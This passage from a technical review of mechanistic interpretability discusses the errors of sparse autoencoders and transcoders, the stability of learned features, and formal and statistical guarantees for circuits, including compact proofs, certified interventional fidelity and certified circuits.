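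Ameisen and colleagues measured this problem by making the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, and grew more with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect the fixed divisors are partly responsible. The graphs are therefore a better guide to what happens a few layers after a change than to its effects much later in the model.

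### What the error term contains

The error term of an SAE is partly predictable from the original activation, so leaving it out of an explanation may matter more than leaving out random noise would. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear function from the original activation x to the error e, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, it explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error. Another linear function explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length.

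We can predict part of the error without understanding it. If an SAE ignored only the second number in every activation x = (x1, x2), the error would be (0, x2), which we could predict perfectly from x. We would then know where the SAE fails but not what x2 represents.

In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear function can predict shrinks as SAEs become larger, as one would expect if larger SAEs learn features that smaller ones missed. The rest stays about the same size when the number of active features is fixed. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, and the one trained on the unpredictable part had a higher reconstruction error and less interpretable features. Gao and colleagues had also found that the reconstruction errors of their SAEs followed a trend that levels off above zero. If these patterns continue, larger SAEs of the same kind will always leave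 part of the activations unexplained.

Both the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error also affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

SAE errors may be no more harmful than other realistic changes of the same size, though they still remove information that the model uses. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gurnee that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction increases the loss more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. But they also cite later work by Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee, in which the gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. The original gap may arise because models are less sensitive to directions in which their activations rarely vary.

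Some of the missing information may be recoverable from other parts of the model. The outputs of SAEs for neighbouring components predicted up to about 10 per cent of the total error. A better method for choosing active features reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent, but barely changed the unpredictable part.

### Whether the features are stable and useful

If features belong to the model and not to the training of its replacement, repeated training runs should find the same ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested this directly on a small network with known features, which compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. A TopK SAE with four active features recovered all 22 in each of three training runs from different random weights. An SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty scored 0.77 on average, where 1 means complete recovery.

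The result depended heavily on the number of active features:

| Active features (k) | Reconstruction error | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00166 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 0.11 |

As the SAEs got better at reconstructing the activations, they got worse at recovering the true features. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a researcher who chose the SAE with the smallest reconstruction error could choose one that recovers them poorly, without noticing. Three runs on such a small network also can't show that features are stable in language models.

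In language models, the features depend on the size of the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the transcoders grew. A broad feature can develop gaps when narrower ones take over some of its cases. For example, a feature for US cities may exclude New York and Los Angeles. Grouping features by hand makes up for some of this, but the explanation then depends partly on who does the grouping.

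How useful the learned features seem depends on what they are compared with. On automated tests of interpretability, the cross-layer transcoders did better than single-layer transcoders, and both did much better than the model's own neurons. When Gao and colleagues tried to solve 61 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment, with a single feature each, SAE features worked substantially better than single numbers from the residual stream. But individual neurons and single residual-stream numbers are weak baselines, since someone who already has labelled examples can train a linear probe on the whole activation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that others have found SAEs to perform poorly at classification and at steering models.

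Developers of these methods mostly defend them as a way to discover mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. Ameisen and colleagues expect better methods to replace cross-layer transcoders and think even graphs of ordinary neurons can be informative. Defending the methods as tools for discovery is a reasonable answer to the poor classification results, because a probe for Texas helps only a researcher who already suspects that the model represents Texas, whereas a researcher can get that idea from an attribution graph.

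But discovery also requires correct labels. When studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied only on examples of text. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum that ends in 5. Most features in a language model concern subjects for which no such complete check exists.

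## What a partial explanation can guarantee

An explanation can still support firm conclusions when it is approximate or covers only some inputs, some components or part of the output. Researchers who have studied one mechanism may want to claim that it contributes to the output, that it is sufficient to produce the output on certain inputs, or that no other mechanism matters. A single experiment can show that a mechanism contributes, but showing that no other mechanism matters requires evidence about all the others.

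### Three claims about one mechanism

One explanation of the XOR network is "y = h1". On the input (0,1), both h1 and the output are 1, and setting h1 to 0 changes the output to 0. This one intervention proves that h1 contributes to the output. Further tests could show how often h1 matters but couldn't overturn this result.

The intervention has to be carried out, because gradients only estimate its effect. Zhang and Wang derived a limit on the error that remains after their correction, but it depends on how quickly the network's curvature changes along the patch, which they estimated from three points. Limits calculated this way held for 82 per cent of the component-prompt pairs they checked in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

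To claim that h1 is sufficient on (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), we have to check all three inputs and specify what replaces h2. The outputs are all correct if we hold h2 at 0, but all wrong if we replace h2 with its mean activation (mean ablation).

Neither result shows that h2 doesn't matter. Since h2 is 0 on all three inputs, swapping its values between them changes nothing, even though the network uses h2. The explanation fails on (1,1), the one input it leaves out, and repeating the tests on the other three would never reveal the failure.

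Even a large number of tests cannot rule out such failures in a language model. If an explanation agrees with the model on n randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of all prompts, because a higher failure rate would probably have caused at least one test to fail. After a million successful tests, the limit is about 3 in a million, which still allows failures on roughly 3 × 10^41 of the 10^47 or so possible ten-token prompts.

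Testing every input doesn't settle the matter either. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a network that combines the outputs of six components with XOR:

v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2

v6 = 0

The network outputs x2 because v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5. If we set everything except v1 to 0, the output is still right on all four inputs, so v1 is sufficient. But if we set only v2 to 0, the output is wrong whenever x1 is 1. Together, v2 and v4 are also sufficient without v1. To show that no other component matters, a researcher would have to test the others in every combination, and 100 components have about 10^30 combinations.

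### Turning an explanation into a proof

A partial explanation can support a guarantee if we assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. In the XOR network, the bias of h2 keeps h2 at 0 unless both inputs are 1, and h1 gives the right output whenever h2 is 0. If we count the case where both inputs are 1 as a failure, we can prove that the network is right on at least three of its four possible inputs, or 75 per cent. This bound is loose, since the true figure is 100 per cent.

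Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each of their proofs combines a program that calculates a number b from a model's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any model with the same architecture, b is never higher than the model's average score. They measure a proof's length by the number of calculations the program needs.

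Running the model on every input gives a perfect bound but the longest proof. Understanding the model can shorten the proof. If researchers know that a network's output depends only on the sum of its 20 binary inputs, they can check 21 sums instead of about a million inputs.

Gross and colleagues tested the approach on transformers trained to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 models from different random weights, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and wrote 102 proof strategies. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

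One proof strategy checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. A head's output is a weighted average, so if the model is right on all such sequences made from the numbers in an input, with the same largest and last number, it is also right on the input itself. Shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest. These are some of the average results:

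| What the proof checks | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Sequences with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Two numbers at a time | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Two numbers at a time, without a trick for adding worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Two numbers at a time, with a cheaper approximation of attention | 31.6% | 2 million |

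The first simplification makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points.

The trick in the table avoids adding worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y is 0 or 10. The sum is always 0, but the lowest values of the two parts are 0 and −10, so adding them gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving the average of one part into the other before looking for the worst case. They can do this because they know which parts of the model vary little.

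They also found that better explanations give tighter bounds. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number being attended to. Among proofs of the same kind, and therefore of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models that fitted this assumption better. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the fit explained 41 per cent of the variance in the bounds.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. But the proofs only establish a bound on the model's accuracy. Running the model on every sequence proves the best possible bound without explaining anything, and a poor bound may come from a weak proof technique rather than a false explanation. A good bound also doesn't rule out another mechanism in the model that gives the same answers.

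### Errors without a known pattern

Gross and colleagues identify unstructured noise as the main obstacle. Small unexplained errors usually cancel in part if they are unrelated, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way unless someone can show that they don't.

This problem appeared even in their one-layer models. The matrix of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices, and a very simple approximation of the product has a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, and suggest that future work may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases.

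*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extended compact proofs to small networks trained on group operations. For each pair of items, it calculates how far the correct answer's score exceeds the highest other score in an idealised version of the network, then subtracts the largest difference between the idealised and real networks' scores. If the result is positive, the real network must answer that pair correctly. The paper warns that the quantity being bounded has to be relevant to the task.

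*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines MLP layers, which the original experiments left out. Checking an MLP layer by brute force means repeating all its multiplications for every input. The paper aims for a bound whose computation time grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs. For a layer with 512 neurons, vectors of 128 numbers and the 12,769 input pairs in addition modulo 113, this would reduce about 840 million steps to about 78,000.

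In June 2026, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlined how one could in principle build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a replacement model that describes several layers with a shared set of features. The limit on the error at layer l has the form:

ε_l = K_l ε_{l−1} + new error at layer l

K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two activations. As with the errors of replacement models, the limit grows rapidly with depth if these factors are above 1. Gross and colleagues encountered the same problem, so a practical proof for a deep model would need much tighter limits on how errors spread.

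### Confidence bounds on interventions

Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain because they concern averages, not worst cases. Earlier hypothesis tests checked whether published circuits met certain criteria. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) instead calculates a range that contains the true value of a score with a chosen level of confidence.

The researcher must first state which population the score describes. This means choosing a distribution D of inputs, a distribution Π of interventions and a score Y between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is:

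θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

An explanation's accuracy can depend on how common each input is. "y = h1" is wrong on (1,1) and right on the other three inputs, so it is right 75 per cent of the time if all four are equally common, and 99 per cent of the time if (1,1) makes up only 1 per cent of inputs.

The same is true of interventions. Asiaee compared a digit-recognition network with simplified versions of it, replacing some activations in both with the values they take on another image. When each activation had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced, the best version with half of the layer's units gave the same answer as the full network 99.0 per cent of the time. When the chance was 50 per cent, they agreed 68.9 per cent of the time.

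Researchers often look at the results while tests are still running and stop when they like what they see. An ordinary 95 per cent interval doesn't allow for this, because every look is another chance to be wrong. One solution is to divide the 5 per cent risk over all possible stopping points:

δ_n = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

margin after n tests = √(ln(2/δ_n) / 2n)

The first test gets a risk of 3.04 per cent, the second 0.76 per cent, the third 0.34 per cent, and so on. The total never exceeds 5 per cent. After 2,000 tests the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for someone who chose the number of tests in advance and looked at the results only once.

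A method based on betting gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, we imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against m at odds that would be fair if m were correct. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. We can therefore reject m as soon as the gambler reaches 20 units.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee mixes these with ordinary random samples and gives less weight to interventions that the search chooses too often, which keeps the score tied to the original population. In a direct comparison, however, ordinary random sampling alone needed the fewest tests at the median, both to confirm a high score and to rule one out.

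Asiaee applied the method to circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. Each circuit's score was the normalised effect of restoring its activations in a corrupted run. With betting, it took 102 tests to certify that the 13-head circuit's average score is at least 90 per cent, and 357 to certify 95 per cent. With the wider intervals, certifying 90 per cent took 1,875 tests, and 2,000 were not enough to certify 95 per cent.

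However, a circuit containing only three name mover heads also passed the 90 per cent threshold, after 110 tests. The clean activations of these heads already include the effects of earlier heads, so the result doesn't show that the three heads do the whole task.

The score can also hide large errors because it counts anything above 1 as 1. In the earlier patching example, restoring only h2 in the XOR network had a normalised effect of 2, which would count as full recovery. Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies estimates for a given score and population but doesn't certify that the score captures the right mechanism. The bound doesn't cover rare failures that barely affect the average. If a researcher picks the best of many circuits, the intervals have to be wider to allow for the selection.

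### Circuits that hold for every nearby input

Hadad and colleagues guarantee more than an average by using verification software, which calculates limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a region. They join a network and a copy of its circuit into one larger network, then use the software to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ.

A circuit can be certified as input-robust or patching-robust. It is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a region, while the excluded components keep fixed values. It is patching-robust if its output stays within δ on chosen inputs when the excluded components take any of the values they would have on inputs from a region.

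In the XOR network, suppose a circuit contains only h1 and we fix h2 at 0. If each input can differ by up to 0.01 from (0,1), h2 can reach at most 0.02 in the full network, so the circuit's output differs from the full network's by at most 0.04. The circuit is therefore input-robust around (0,1) for a tolerance of 0.05. Around (1,1), the outputs differ by about 2, so the circuit isn't input-robust there. It also isn't patching-robust if the region for replacements includes (1,1), because h2 can then be 1.

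Patching robustness comes closest to showing that nothing outside a circuit matters, but the result depends on which replacements the researcher allows. In the six-component network, replacing everything except v1 with values from a single other input never changes the output, because v2 and v3 still cancel, as do v4 and v5. The output can change if the replacements for v2 and v3 come from different inputs.

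Hadad and colleagues tested networks that classify digits, objects and traffic signs, and one that analyses images for taxiing aircraft. They divided the networks into 8 to 72 components, each a neuron or an image filter. Each guarantee covered small regions around three images. Only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits that passed tests on sampled inputs were robust throughout these regions. The certified circuits were always robust and only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

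Certifying patching robustness took up to 90 minutes, and for the object classifier the average certified circuit contained 65.6 of the 72 filters. Even with a guarantee, a circuit that includes nearly the whole network doesn't simplify the explanation much.

A certified circuit can still contain unnecessary components. In the six-component example, the circuit made up of v1, v2 and v3 fails if we remove any one of them, but we can remove v2 and v3 together because v1 is sufficient alone. Hadad and colleagues prove that removing components one at a time avoids this problem if the circuit must have both kinds of robustness, the replacements cover at least the same region as the inputs, and values from different inputs can be mixed freely.

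### Circuits that stay the same when the data changes

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify the search for a circuit instead of the circuit's behaviour. Their question is whether a component would still belong to the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced a few of the examples used to find it. The method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
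2. Repeat this many times, usually 1,000, and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
3. Keep a component if it appears in more than a share τ of runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise, leave the decision open and omit the component from the circuit.

With r edits to the data, a random selection avoids all the edited examples with probability p^r. In those cases the search gives the same result as before, so a component's share can fall by at most 1 − p^r. A component that started above τ therefore stays above one half if r is no greater than:

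log(1.5 − τ) / log p

For image networks, Anani and colleagues mostly used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which allows one edit. For GPT-2 small they used up to p = 0.99, which allows as many as 59 edits. But they had only 100 training prompts per task, so at p = 0.99 each search used about one prompt on average.

The theorem states that a certified decision stays the same after the edits, but the proof shows only that the majority result across runs stays the same. Suppose a search includes a component unless one particular example is present. When p is 0.6, adding this example lowers the share of runs that include the component from 1 to 0.6. Most runs still include it, but the share no longer reaches 0.95, so the method would now omit the component.

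Stability is also different from faithfulness. A search that returned h1 for the XOR network whatever the data would be perfectly stable but would leave out h2. Certified circuits for ResNet-101 correctly classified 94 per cent of a set of difficult photographs, while the full network managed only 7 per cent. Anani and colleagues present this as better generalisation, but it also means that the circuits disagree with the network on most of these images and so poorly explain what it does with them. The test also used only images of the class that each circuit was meant to recognise, so a circuit that always answered with that class would score 100 per cent.

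The results for language are easier to interpret because the full model already did well. For the two-names task, the certified circuit used 12.9 per cent of GPT-2 small's edges, compared with 30 per cent for an ordinary EAP-IG circuit, and both were always right on new prompts of the same kind. The procedure also takes little computing time. Anani and colleagues reused calculations to complete 1,000 searches for a ResNet-101 circuit in 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single search.

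### How far the guarantees reach

| Method | Inputs covered | Interventions covered | Largest networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | All 16.8 million sequences in the task | None; the theorem concerns the model's normal accuracy | One-layer transformers with 8,320 weights |
| Certified interventional fidelity (Asiaee) | An average over a chosen distribution | An average over a chosen distribution | GPT-2 small, with about 124 million weights |
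| Provable circuit discovery (Hadad and colleagues) | Every input in small regions around chosen images | Every set of values that the excluded components take on inputs from a chosen region | Image networks divided into up to 72 components |
| Certified circuits (Anani and colleagues) | None; the guarantee concerns edits to the examples used in the search | None | GPT-2 small and standard image networks |

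The methods that work on GPT-2 small certify an average score or the stability of a search, while those that rule out every failure within their scope work only on much smaller networks or small regions of input. For a language model, these methods can help show that a mechanism contributes or is usually sufficient under stated conditions, but none can yet rule out that other mechanisms also matter.
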